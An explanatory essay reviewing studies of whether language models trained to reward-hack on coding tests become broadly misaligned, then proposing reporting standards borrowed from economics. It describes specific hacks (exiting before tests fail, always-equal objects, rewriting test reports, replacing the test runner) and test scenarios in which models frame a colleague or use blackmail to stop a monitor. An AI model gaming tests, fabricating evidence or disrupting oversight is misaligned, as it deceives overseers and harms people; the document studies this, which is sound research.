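The pricing dispute is mostly about how to explain a result that other teams can reproduce. Researchers who train language models to cheat on coding tests are still getting different results. Most find that the models learn to cheat, but some then see broad misalignment and others see hardly any.

The dispute began in November 2025, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. The researchers had given the models information about the hacks beforehand, either in a system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's message) or through invented documents in an earlier stage of training. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's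 models or environments, so they have had to build their own versions of the experiment.

### Four open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom (March 2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe an attempted replication at the UK AI Security Institute. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. As in Anthropic's study, a model could cheat by ending the program before any test failed, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or by rewriting the test report.

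In the prompted setting, the system prompt described these hacks and asked the model not to use them. The researchers trained each model with three strengths of a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting version. All four models learned to hack with most of these strengths. In the document-trained setting, the researchers used no penalty and trained each model with two seeds. Both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds. Neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed, although two runs without hacking can't rule out that a model would hack in most runs.

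Hacking was therefore fairly consistent, but misalignment wasn't. Most of it came from two tests:

- In *Frame Colleague*, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules. It can fabricate a violation.
- In *Monitor Disruption*, the model learns that a new system will soon be able to detect misaligned AI. It also gets information that it could use for blackmail to stop the system.

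The document-trained runs that hacked had these rates of misaligned answers:

| Run | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | General questions | Questions about alignment | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

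The two seeds of Olmo 7B differed by 26 points on Frame Colleague. If each score comes from 100 answers, as the whole percentages suggest, sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than 14 points. The rest must come from differences between the runs or between the checkpoints. With only two runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average rate would span 0% to 100%.

Which seed looks worse also depends on the test. In both models, one seed framed the colleague more often and the other disrupted the monitor more often.

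The published averages are too low because each one is the sum of four scores divided by six. Golechha and colleagues had dropped two of Anthropic's six tests because the tests didn't suit open models. One counted evasive answers as misaligned, and the other required the model to decode a cipher. The averages seem to include both as zeros. Dividing by four would give averages from 8.6% to 19.3% instead of 5.7% to 12.8%. The error doesn't affect comparisons within the study, but it could mislead anyone comparing these averages with another study's.

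### Controls and checkpoints

To test whether hacking caused the misalignment, Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the hacks disabled. In the document-trained setting, Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than this control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, even with the 65% run, because the control had also become more misaligned. Document training alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

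One pair of prompted runs shows why the control matters. Olmo 7B framed the colleague 18% of the time both without a penalty and with the strongest one. In a reply to a reader, the researchers say that Olmo 7B did not learn to hack without the penalty. If they mean the same run, hacking can't explain its 18%. (An appendix describes the hacking rates at these two strengths as similar, so they may mean a different run.)

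For all but one run, the researchers picked a checkpoint by hand, just after hacking had peaked. They had reason not to always use the last checkpoint, because in several long runs the reward collapsed to almost nothing before the model learned to hack again, and the last checkpoint could have fallen in between. But "just after the peak" still leaves some choice of checkpoint, and misalignment may change quickly around that point.

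The most extreme cases came from a configuration mistake that also gave document-trained models the prompt about hacks. Olmo 7B then framed the colleague in 44% of answers with seed 1 and 71% with seed 2, although seed 1 had scored higher before. GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than its comparison models.

The researchers had also tried larger models, harder problems and different descriptions of the hacks to find stronger misalignment. Such a search would tend to raise the reported rates, so it can't explain why they stayed fairly low.

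### Tests that expect the wrong answer

Jose and Stastny got a clearer result in September 2026 with a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems to require wrong answers, so a correct program failed and the model had to cheat to pass. It could end the program early or hard-code the expected outputs. The system prompt described both tricks as reward hacks but, unlike the Institute's prompt, contained no request to avoid them.

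Training lasted only 24 steps, but by the end the runs that learned to hack did so almost every time. This fits the earlier account of group-based training, since no honest solutions compete with the hack. Misalignment rose at about the same time as hacking, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the document-trained version of Llama described earlier.

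The increase in the original model's misalignment score depends heavily on the Monitor Disruption test. Without that test, the score rose only from 0.265 before training to 0.298 after the model learned to hack. The document-trained model's score rose about four times as much, from 0.298 to 0.432. Jose and Stastny acknowledge a dispute over whether the kind of scenario behind Monitor Disruption is realistic, so the figures that exclude it deserve as much attention as the main chart.

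Monitor Disruption gave very different results in the two studies. Llama's rate rose from about 0% to about 90% after document training, before any reinforcement learning. The Institute's document-trained Olmo models had rates between 4% and 15%, even after they had learned to hack. The documents could explain some of this difference, because those for Llama praised reward hacking, while the Institute's mainly described it. The judging also differed. For Llama, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole transcript and another read only the emails, and an answer counted as misaligned if either copy flagged it.

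### More hacking, little misalignment

Several other groups have tried to make models hack. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four more open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for 500 steps on competition problems with the Institute's three hacks. All four learned to hack in both the prompted and the document-trained setting. Instructions not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. The researchers counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known hack, passed the flawed tests and failed a secure version of them. Their experiments concern how hacking spreads between agents, so they support only the first half of Anthropic's claim.

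EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers changed the exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts, but never reached a high hacking rate in any run within their budget. Even the modest rates they measured were inflated, because some genuine but buggy solutions passed the weaker tests and were counted as hacks.

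EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally capable, each finding about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

Yudelson and Ivanov report the result least like Anthropic's in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of software tasks and never told the models which hacks existed, but both learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, and it eventually replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also hacked more in some new environments. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes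 failed Monitor Disruption both before and after training.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to cause misalignment deliberately. Partway through training, they added a prompt in which they told the model that reward hacking was evil and that it must never hack. Hacking dropped briefly and then came back, and misalignment didn't change.

| | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny | Yudelson and Ivanov | EleutherAI (reinforcement learning) |
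|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Mainly Qwen 3 8B and 14B |
| Environment | Competition problems, 3 hacks | 103 problems with wrong tests, 2 hacks | Varied software tasks, many hacks | About 750 problems, 26 exploits |
| Source of knowledge about hacks | Prompt, documents or both | Prompt, in some runs also documents | Own exploration | Own exploration, with clues in the problems |
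| Length | Past peak hacking | 24 steps | Varied | Varied |
| Runs | 1 per model and penalty, or 2 per model with documents | 5 per condition, or 4 with documents | Perhaps too few, by their own account | Many variations |
| Checkpoint | Picked by hand after peak hacking | Final | Late, before GPT-OSS's output degraded | Hacking tracked throughout |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6, strict | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Secure version of the tests |
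| Result | Mostly consistent hacking, inconsistent misalignment | Hacking, with misalignment | Hacking, almost no misalignment | Little hacking unless asked |

This table may be missing other failed attempts. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several private attempts to produce misalignment by teaching models to hack failed, and that nobody published them for that reason. This is only one person's recollection, but if it's accurate, leaving out failed studies could make misalignment look more typical than it is, just as reporting only a striking run does.

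### Prompts that permit hacking

The sharpest disagreement is about *inoculation prompting*, a remedy in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, in the hope that it won't learn to see itself as a model that does bad things. Anthropic has already used it on at least two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, according to the company's risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

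Jose and Stastny tried two of these prompts. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to make the grading script pass. In the other, they asked it to hack whenever possible, explaining that this would help the developers find weaknesses. Llama still learned to hack, but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to.

The Institute didn't find this benefit. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times, once with each of six prompt endings, which ranged from a ban on hacking to a request for it. Olmo learned to hack in all six runs, and soonest in the run with the request. That run also ended up the most misaligned on average.

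That is weak evidence, because two of the six prompts permitted hacking, and one of them would come out worst a third of the time even if the wording made no difference. When a reader pointed to the low rates and wide error bars, the researchers agreed that the experiment provides little evidence about inoculation prompts.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. It used the strongest penalty, and the researchers later found more misalignment without a penalty, so an inoculation prompt had less misalignment to reduce. Suppose a prompt cut the Frame Colleague rate from 18% to 9%. By the power formula given earlier, detecting this drop would take about 10 runs per prompt if seeds varied as much as the two document-trained runs of Olmo 32B, and about 65 if they varied as much as those of Olmo 7B. The Institute had one run per prompt, so its result is compatible with the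 benefit that Jose and Stastny found.

The p-values Jose and Stastny report for whole runs compare document-trained hackers with the other groups, not ordinary hackers with inoculated ones. The benefit of inoculation might also come from using a fixed prompt rather than from the permission in it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt during training can stop a learned habit from appearing when that prompt is absent, because the model learns to behave that way only when it sees the prompt. Jose and Stastny partly control for this, since their other prompted runs also used a fixed prompt, which described the hacks. But the inoculated runs had extra sentences, and testing whether the meaning of those sentences mattered would require a comparison with neutral text of the same length.

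A model that passes a test may also still be misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning in *Conditional misalignment*. They found that inoculation prompts removed misalignment on ordinary questions but left some when the test prompt resembled the training prompt. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger it. The misalignment was weaker but still present when models trained on their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning.

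Dubiński and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they tested another remedy, mixing bad data with good. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. Yudelson and Ivanov's near-zero scores might hide a similar gap, since their models had trained almost entirely on software tasks.

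### What could explain the different results

Different judging could explain part of the difference. The Institute's judge flagged only clear signs of bad intent, such as power-seeking or deliberate harm, because the original judges had marked gibberish and confusion from open models as misaligned. A looser judge can exaggerate the effect of training if training also makes a model less coherent. In an invented example, 1 of 100 answers is malicious and 2 are garbled before training, while 6 of 100 are malicious and 12 are garbled afterwards. A judge that flags both kinds would report a rise from 3% to 18%, while one that flags only malicious answers would report a rise from 1% to 6%.

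Loose judging can't easily explain the benefit of inoculation prompts, though. Jose and Stastny used the same judge with and without the prompts, so a loose judge would produce a false benefit only if the prompts also made the answers less garbled.

The choice of model probably matters. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, its average score rose by only about 4 points. Low scores after reward hacking may therefore partly reflect how this model responds to any such training, or how strict the tests are. The model can't be the whole explanation, though, because both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning but not after hacking in reinforcement learning.

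The environment strongly affects whether a model hacks. GPT-OSS 120B never learned to hack in the Institute's two document-trained runs, but it learned readily in Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks. The environment's effect on misalignment is less clear. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model with only three hacks to learn just memorises them, and that more varied hacks would change its character more. Yudelson and Ivanov started with the same intuition, but they used much more varied hacks and found less misalignment. They now think it possible that a few memorised hacks teach a model to see itself as a cheat, while varied ones teach it a set of separate skills. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

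Another possible explanation is the models' prior knowledge of the hacks. In the three studies that found misalignment, the models had been told about the hacks in prompts or documents, but in Yudelson and Ivanov's study they hadn't. Perhaps a model has to recognise that it is cheating before its wider behaviour changes. Yet a model that writes "let's cheat" seems to recognise this, and GPT-OSS still stayed aligned on the tests.

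The checkpoint rule seems less important to the overall disagreement. One team measured just after hacking peaked and the other at the end of training, but the models were hacking heavily at both points. In Jose and Stastny's document-trained runs, misalignment stayed flat after hacking peaked, so an earlier checkpoint would have given about the same result. The rule matters more for the gap between two Olmo seeds, where measuring a few steps earlier or later could have changed a score.

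The published results aren't enough to rank these explanations, because the Institute's study and Jose and Stastny's used different models, problems, hacks, prompt wording, lengths of training, tests and judges. Running either study with more seeds would make its result more precise but wouldn't show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

### An experiment that would separate them

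The Institute has published transcripts and some of its checkpoints, so each team could use its judge to score the other's answers. This would be the easiest step because it needs no training. If the two sets of results were much closer when scored by the same judge, much of the dispute would be about measurement.

Testing the remaining explanations requires a crossed experiment, in which every model trains in every environment. A reasonable version would train Llama-3.3-70B and Olmo 32B on both the altered tests and the competition problems, using three prompts. All three prompts would describe the hacks. One would also give permission to hack, another would add a neutral passage of the same length, and the third would add nothing. Ten seeds for each combination would make 2 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 120 runs. Because each run counts towards several comparisons, there would be 60 runs for each model,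 60 for each environment and 40 for each prompt.

Another 40 runs with the flaws patched, ten for each combination of model and environment, would show how much misalignment comes from the training itself. All 160 runs would need the same penalty and a checkpoint rule fixed in advance. The researchers would also have to test the models with both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble training, or they could conclude that misalignment was gone when it was only hidden.

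If Llama became misaligned in both environments and Olmo in neither, the main explanation would be the model. If both became misaligned only with the altered tests, it would be the environment. Comparing permission with the neutral passage would test the remedy. If they reduced misalignment equally, the permission itself would have no effect. If permission reduced misalignment in Llama but not in Olmo, both teams could have been right about their own models.

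## What a report of misbehaviour should state

That experiment would take 160 training runs, but a published table with one row per run would have prevented some of the confusion in the coding dispute with very little extra work. It would have shown, for instance, whether the model had learned to hack in the Olmo 7B run where it framed its colleague in 18% of answers, which readers can't tell now.

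Economists have long argued over missing data and undisclosed choices, and some of the rules they adopted would also suit training runs. The standard proposed here has twelve items, each in italics where it first appears. Some are common practice in economics or machine learning, and others are new.

### Replications and robustness tests

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute described their work as a replication of Anthropic's study. Whether it failed depends partly on what "replication" means. Clemens (2015), in *The Meaning of Failed Replications*, proposes that a follow-up study is a replication only if its results should match the original's on average when both studies are repeated many times. Clemens calls any other follow-up a robustness test. Clemens divides each group into two types, and all four have a counterpart in training runs.

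| Type | In economics | With training runs | Replication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Same analysis, same data | Score the saved answers again with the same judge | Yes |
| Reproduction | Same analysis, new sample of the same population | Train with new seeds and change nothing else | Yes |
| Reanalysis | Different analysis, same data | Score the saved answers with another judge or cut-off | No |
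| Extension | Same analysis, another country or period | Train another model or use other tasks | No |

If a replication gives a different result, the reason must be chance, a mistake or fraud. A robustness test can give a different result simply because the result depends on what the researchers changed.

By this definition, the Institute's study was a robustness test, since it used other models, other problems and a stricter judge. Its low rates of misalignment therefore don't show that Anthropic measured anything wrongly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso came much closer to replicating the pricing experiment, using the same market and learning method. But they replaced the stability rule with a fixed budget, and a different stopping rule can change the average result. Only the five pairs they trained under the original rule come close to a strict replication.

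Clemens (2015) reports in *The meaning of replication and robustness* that earlier writers had used 41 conflicting definitions of replication, and that about two-thirds of the recent critiques he classified were not replications by his own definition. One reply, *Replication Talk Costs Lives* (2015), rejects the separation of replication from robustness testing. That objection is partly right, because a result that appears under only one stopping rule isn't much use, even if everyone can reproduce it. Still, readers tend to suspect carelessness or fraud when they hear that a replication failed, and a study of a different model gives them no reason to suspect either.

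Researchers can also disagree about what counts as success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), thirteen ways of judging the same replications gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

A report should first state whether it claims that a behaviour exists, how often it occurs, or what causes it, because different results would contradict each claim. Other runs without the behaviour can't refute a well-documented claim that it exists. If a researcher reports misbehaviour in 8 of 20 runs and another finds it in 1 of 100 with the same settings, the first researcher's claim about frequency is doubtful. Finding that misbehaviour is just as common without the supposed cause casts doubt on a claim about the cause.

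### Fourteen missing rows

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries' economies shrank by 0.1% a year on average when government debt was above 90% of GDP, and grew by 2.8% when it was between 60% and 90%.

In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated the first figure from the original spreadsheet and got growth of 2.2%. The data from 1946 to 2009 contained 110 country-years (one country in one year) with debt above 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out 14 of them, from Australia, Canada and New Zealand in the late 1940s, without saying so. A formula that stopped five rows too early left out another 25, all from Belgium.

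They had also averaged each country's growth and then given every country the same weight. After the exclusions, New Zealand had one year left, 1951, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as 19 years of British growth.

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All 110 country-years, equal weight for each | 2.2% |
| 14 country-years left out | 1.9% |
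| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Both of these choices | 0.3% |
| Both choices and the formula error | 0.0% |
| All of these and a copying error | −0.1% |

Each choice alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 1.9. New Zealand grew by 2.6% on average over its five high-debt years, so giving it a full country's weight changes the average little when all five are included, but much more when only 1951 is included. A researcher who checked one choice at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

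When a result depends on choices made in the analysis, economists sometimes draw a *specification curve*. They repeat the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and plot the results from smallest to largest. For training runs, two stopping points, two units and two ways of handling unconverged runs would give eight rates, which fit in a small table.

The correct weights are open to debate. Herndon and colleagues prefer to count country-years equally, but they concede that 19 consecutive years in one country may not carry 19 times as much information as one year. If the correlation between years in the same country were 0.3, the design effect would make Britain's 19 years worth about three independent ones, so neither counting years equally nor counting countries equally would be quite right. The same problem arises when a researcher pools runs with very different numbers of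 rollouts. A report should name the unit and give the number of runs and the number of samples from each.

It should also list *every run started* and state whether it finished, crashed, was stopped by hand or was excluded, and why. Medical researchers already do this for patients, in a diagram that accounts for everyone who entered a trial. The list should include any pilot runs that the researcher could have reported had they turned out well. The researcher can then calculate *bounds for missing runs* with one line of arithmetic.

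After the correction, average growth was still one percentage point lower above 90% than in the group below (2.2% against 3.2%), but the sudden collapse that had made the paper famous was gone.

### Choices that honest researchers make differently

In 2021, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million trade records. One hypothesis was that the market's efficiency hadn't changed over time. The middle half of the teams' estimates of the yearly change spanned 6.7 percentage points, about twice the spread that their typical sampling error would produce. The teams had little reason to hunt for a striking result, because every team that finished was guaranteed co-authorship. Their estimates tended to be closer together on questions that left them fewer decisions.

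Some analytical choices affect results more than others. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the Institute for Replication had researchers reanalyse 110 articles. When they made other reasonable choices, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. When they changed the outcome measure, 45% did, though that figure comes from only 96 estimates. In a study of misbehaviour, the outcome measure is the judge and its cut-off, so a report should give results for more than one of each.

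A report should state the stopping rule and give results at half and double the training length. If the misbehaviour rate is 38% at half the length, 40% at the end and 41% at double, readers can treat it as fairly settled. If it goes from 15% to 40% to 65%, the reported rate mostly reflects when training ended. Half-length results need only a saved checkpoint and another round of tests. If the learning rate depends on the planned length, that checkpoint will differ somewhat from the end of a shorter run, and the report should mention this. Doubling the length is expensive, so extending a few randomly chosen runs is a reasonable compromise.

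A report should give the length of each run in steps or rollouts. Patterson and colleagues explain that counting episodes, which are complete attempts at a task, can make comparisons between agents misleading. One agent might take 9,999 steps to explore a maze in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100. In the second episode, the first agent looks like the faster learner, although it has had about a hundred times as much practice.

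*The exploration left at the stop* shows whether an agent settled on its behaviour or just ran out of chances to change it. For a pricing agent, this is the expected number of random moves in the final window. A language model has no such exploration rate, so a useful substitute would be the share of training problems on which all its attempts earn the same reward, since the model learns nothing from those problems in group-based training.

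A report should also state *the checkpoint rule and when the researcher fixed it*. Verma gives an example of why the date matters. Of several methods for stabilising the training of a language model, one had the best validation accuracy at step 40, and another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps, about 67% above one of its rivals. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have declared either the winner, which Verma calls "a reward hack you run on yourself".

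Small tests make a late choice even riskier. One checkpoint of Verma's search agent scored 66.7% on a test of about 36 questions but 55.6% on a test of 500.

Economists fix such choices in a *pre-analysis plan*, a dated document they file before they see the results. For a training run, a few lines in a public file would be enough. The plan can include a rule for runs that go wrong. For example, Golechha and colleagues, whose runs sometimes collapsed late in training, could have decided in advance to use the last checkpoint before the reward fell below half of its peak.

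### Seeds, controls and frozen agents

A report should list the seeds, what each one controlled, and how many were used at each stage of training. The count is needed for each stage because, for example, four reinforcement-learning runs from one document-trained model repeat only the second stage. The report should also give run-level intervals to show how much the result could vary with new seeds.

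Even the same seed may give a different result later. Verma describes a number that nobody could reproduce until someone found that a software update had changed the outcome. Verma's records therefore include the model version, the software versions and a fingerprint of the test script.

Every misbehaviour rate also needs a control, such as a model trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed. For pricing agents, one control is a pair that sets prices at random, because the profit gain depends on which prices are available. Random pricing gave a profit gain of about 50% with the original 15 prices. When den Boer and colleagues centred the 15 prices on the competitive one, the gain from random pricing was −51%. A trained pair with a profit gain of 30% would therefore do worse than random pricing with the original prices, but far better with the centred ones.

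The control and the trained model have to take exactly the same test. Verma found that one trained model scored 16.7 points higher than its starting version when both answered directly, but 23.6 points lower when both reasoned first.

Under the standard, a report that makes claims about what an agent has learned should include *tests on frozen agents*, because an agent that keeps learning may change during the test, as the re-matched pricing agents did.

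Den Boer and colleagues set a higher bar for anyone who claims that a pricing algorithm could collude in practice. They have five minimum requirements:

- Demand should vary at random, as it does in real markets.
- The firms shouldn't know how demand depends on price, and nobody should use that knowledge to choose their price lists.
- The researcher should measure profit in the way the firms care about it, which usually includes the profits they earn while learning.
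- The firms shouldn't have to start their algorithms at the same moment under matching conditions.
- The algorithm should also do well against reasonable competitive algorithms, because a firm can't assume that its rival uses the same one.

They consider the last requirement crucial, and tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts towards prices that have earned more. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning agents each had a profit gain of 0.49, counting discounted profits from the start of training. When one firm switched to Exp3, its gain rose to 0.62 and its rival's fell to 0.26. So each firm has a reason to switch, and the firm that stays with Q-learning loses almost half of its gain. (With the original discount factor of 0.95, all the pairings earned about the same, because only the first 165 periods mattered and neither algorithm learned much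 in that time.)

A firm might still choose Q-learning if it knew its rival would too, but then the firms would be close to an agreement. These five requirements are mostly about whether a simulation resembles a market, so they matter for a claim about real prices. A researcher who only wants to show that two agents can learn to punish each other doesn't have to meet them.

### One row per run

The last item is *a released table with one row per run*. It might look like this invented example:

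| Run | Seed | Loophole | Steps | How it ended | Onset of hacking | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Open | 400 | Budget | Step 210 | 38 of 200 |
| 2 | 12 | Open | 400 | Budget | None by 400 | 3 of 200 |
| 3 | 13 | Open | 180 | Crash | None by 180 | Not tested |
| 4 | 11 | Closed | 400 | Budget | Not applicable | 4 of 200 |

A reader can use such a table to change the unit, drop or keep the crashed run, and calculate any of the intervals. The table contains no model weights or dangerous transcripts, so even a secretive company could publish it.

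Waiting for readers to request details is a poor substitute for including them in the report. Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's debt result from the data on their website, and found the problems only after the pair sent their working spreadsheet. But in a project described in FHI 360's *Is the evidence we use in international development verifiable?*, authors refused to provide data and code for 59 of 109 articles.

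Larger surveys have found similar results. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Miske and colleagues, sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Only 24% had data available. The team tested 143 papers and reproduced 53.6% of them precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. The other 457 papers were not tested, so the share of all 600 that is at least approximately reproducible could be anywhere from 18%, if none of those 457 are, to 94%, if all of them are.

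Miske and colleagues had more success reproducing findings from journals that require data sharing. This doesn't prove the requirement helps, since careful researchers may prefer such journals. An announcement of the results, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* (2026), calls for further research on cause and effect.

Changes over time provide somewhat better evidence. Among the twelve journals in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the share of papers with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor, who checks the files before publication, much of the improvement came within a year. The Institute for Replication reproduced about 85% of the results it checked from these journals, though it warns that its sample is favourable.

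Papers with raw data or more complete code were no more robust than the others. Rules on sharing data and code make arithmetic errors easier to catch but don't stop researchers from choosing a fragile measure, so the standard also covers stopping, checkpoints and controls.

Machine learning has relied more on checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, introduced one in 2019 along with a policy that encouraged authors to share code. The share of accepted papers with code went from about half to about three-quarters in a year, though it's unclear how much of that rise came from the checklist rather than the policy. More recent versions include questions about error bars and about computing time used on failed experiments that the paper leaves out. The question about computing time is close to a request to report every run started, but a total in GPU-hours doesn't show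 what happened in the failed runs.

### Which items each claim needs

Few studies need to report all twelve items in full. A study that claims only that a behaviour can occur needs to report much less than one that makes claims about how often it occurs or what causes it.

| Item | Existence | Frequency | Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often advised, seldom labelled |
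| Unit | No | Yes | Yes | Existing, but uneven |
| Every run started and its fate | Number of attempts | Yes | Yes | Standard in medicine, new here |
| Stopping rule, with half and double the length | Step at which it occurred | Yes | Yes | Rule existing, extra lengths new |
| Exploration left at the stop | No | Yes | Yes | New |
| Checkpoint rule and its date | How the researcher found the case | Yes | Yes | Standard for plans in economics, new here |
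| Seeds | One is enough | Yes | Yes | Existing |
| Run-level intervals | No | Yes | Yes, for the difference | Existing, but uneven |
| Bounds for missing runs | No | Yes | Yes | Existing in statistics, new here |
| Control | Check for false alarms | Yes | Yes | Existing |
| Tests on frozen agents | No | If about a finished agent | Yes | Existing for pricing agents |
| Table with one row per run | Full record of the case | Yes | Yes | Data sharing existing, this format new |

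For an existence claim, the full record must include the prompts and everything people did to help the model. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the behaviour was the model's own, which was the problem with the TaskRabbit anecdote about GPT-4.

### The form filled in

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing study meets most of the standard. The intervals below are calculated from its published results.

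| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Mechanism: whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high |
| Unit | A pair of agents, which is one run; single agents in some tests |
| Runs | 1,024 in the main experiment, all analysed; one much longer run; five under the original stability rule; 1,024 more for each other price grid |
| Stopping rule | Two million steps; the longer run had ten million |
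| Exploration left | Almost none: 0.03% per period if it faded as in the original main case |
| Checkpoint | The last one in every run |
| Seeds | A different one for each run, published |
| Run-level intervals | Average collusion index 0.668 (0.657 to 0.679); one-period price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs (91% to 94%) |
| Missing runs | None |
| Control | 1,024 pairs with random tables |
| Frozen agents | Yes, in every test |
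| Table of runs | Final agents, seeds and code published, so anyone can build one |

The stopping rule is the weakest entry. The ten-million-step run ended with a collusion index of 0.642, which is reassuringly close to the average of 0.668, but it is only one run. Saving every pair at one million steps would have provided a half-length result without extra training.

The choice of unit also affects how readers interpret the main finding. Of the agents, 6% were playing a best response to their partner, but the pair was in equilibrium in only 1 of 1,024 runs (exact interval 0.002% to 0.5%). A reader who saw only the 6% could easily overestimate how often the agents had reached an equilibrium.

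### When a laboratory has only one run

The obvious objection is cost. People most want to know about the largest models, and nobody will pay to train one thirty times just to complete a report.

The standard doesn't require it. A company with one run can't estimate how often its training method produces a misbehaving model, and the form simply makes it say so. If that one run misbehaves, the exact interval for the run-level rate goes from 2.5% to 100%. But the company can still report quite a lot:

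- how many runs it started at that scale, and what happened to the others
- how often this particular model misbehaves, with an interval based on the test samples
- the same rate at earlier checkpoints
- what happens in short continuations from one checkpoint, with and without a suspected cause
- how much smaller models vary between seeds, with a warning that large ones may vary more or less

In practice, the statement might be as short as this invented one:

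> We started two runs and lost one to a hardware fault at step 900. The finished model cheated in 120 of 1,000 test attempts (12%, interval 10% to 14%). Halfway through training, it cheated in 3% of attempts. We do not know how often this method would produce such a model.

The last sentence stops readers from taking the interval of 10% to 14% as a forecast for the next model.

Checking a published study is also becoming easier. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) describe an AI-assisted system that collects a paper's data and code, runs the analysis and compares the output with the published tables. They applied it to a sample of 384 political science studies. Such a system could check a table of runs in the same way, although it wouldn't reduce the compute needed for the training runs.

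### Urgent warnings

A second objection is that a long form delays warnings. If a model has just tried to sabotage its own shutdown, the developer shouldn't spend a month on specification curves before telling anyone.

That is a good argument for publishing existence claims quickly, and meeting the standard for them takes little work. A developer can describe the case, attach the record, give the number of attempts and add "we have not yet measured how often this happens". Missing information can be entered as "not recorded". "2 of 3 runs" takes no longer to write than "67% of runs" and is much harder to misread.

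A percentage published without a list of the data behind it can do lasting damage. "Growth in a Time of Debt" came out in 2010, and Herndon and colleagues published their first critique in April 2013. In between, politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper's result to support spending cuts. The budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth. With a list of the country-years used, someone could have found the missing rows in an afternoon.

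Preparing the table would burden small teams, who may have a worrying result but not a spare week. They could publish the warning first and add the table later. Readers would then know which parts to treat as provisional.

### Fixed plans and exploratory work

Researchers also worry that fixed plans get in the way of discovery. Nobody can write a rule in advance for behaviour they haven't imagined. For example, no researcher would have planned to search o3's reasoning for the word "watchers".

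A plan only has to cover the claim the researcher wants readers to treat as tested. Everything else can go in the paper labelled "exploratory". If an exploratory result looks important, the researcher can write down the measure and the checkpoint rule, then train new runs. If training new runs isn't practical, the researcher can set aside half of the existing seeds before looking at the results, which gives a weaker test but needs no extra training.

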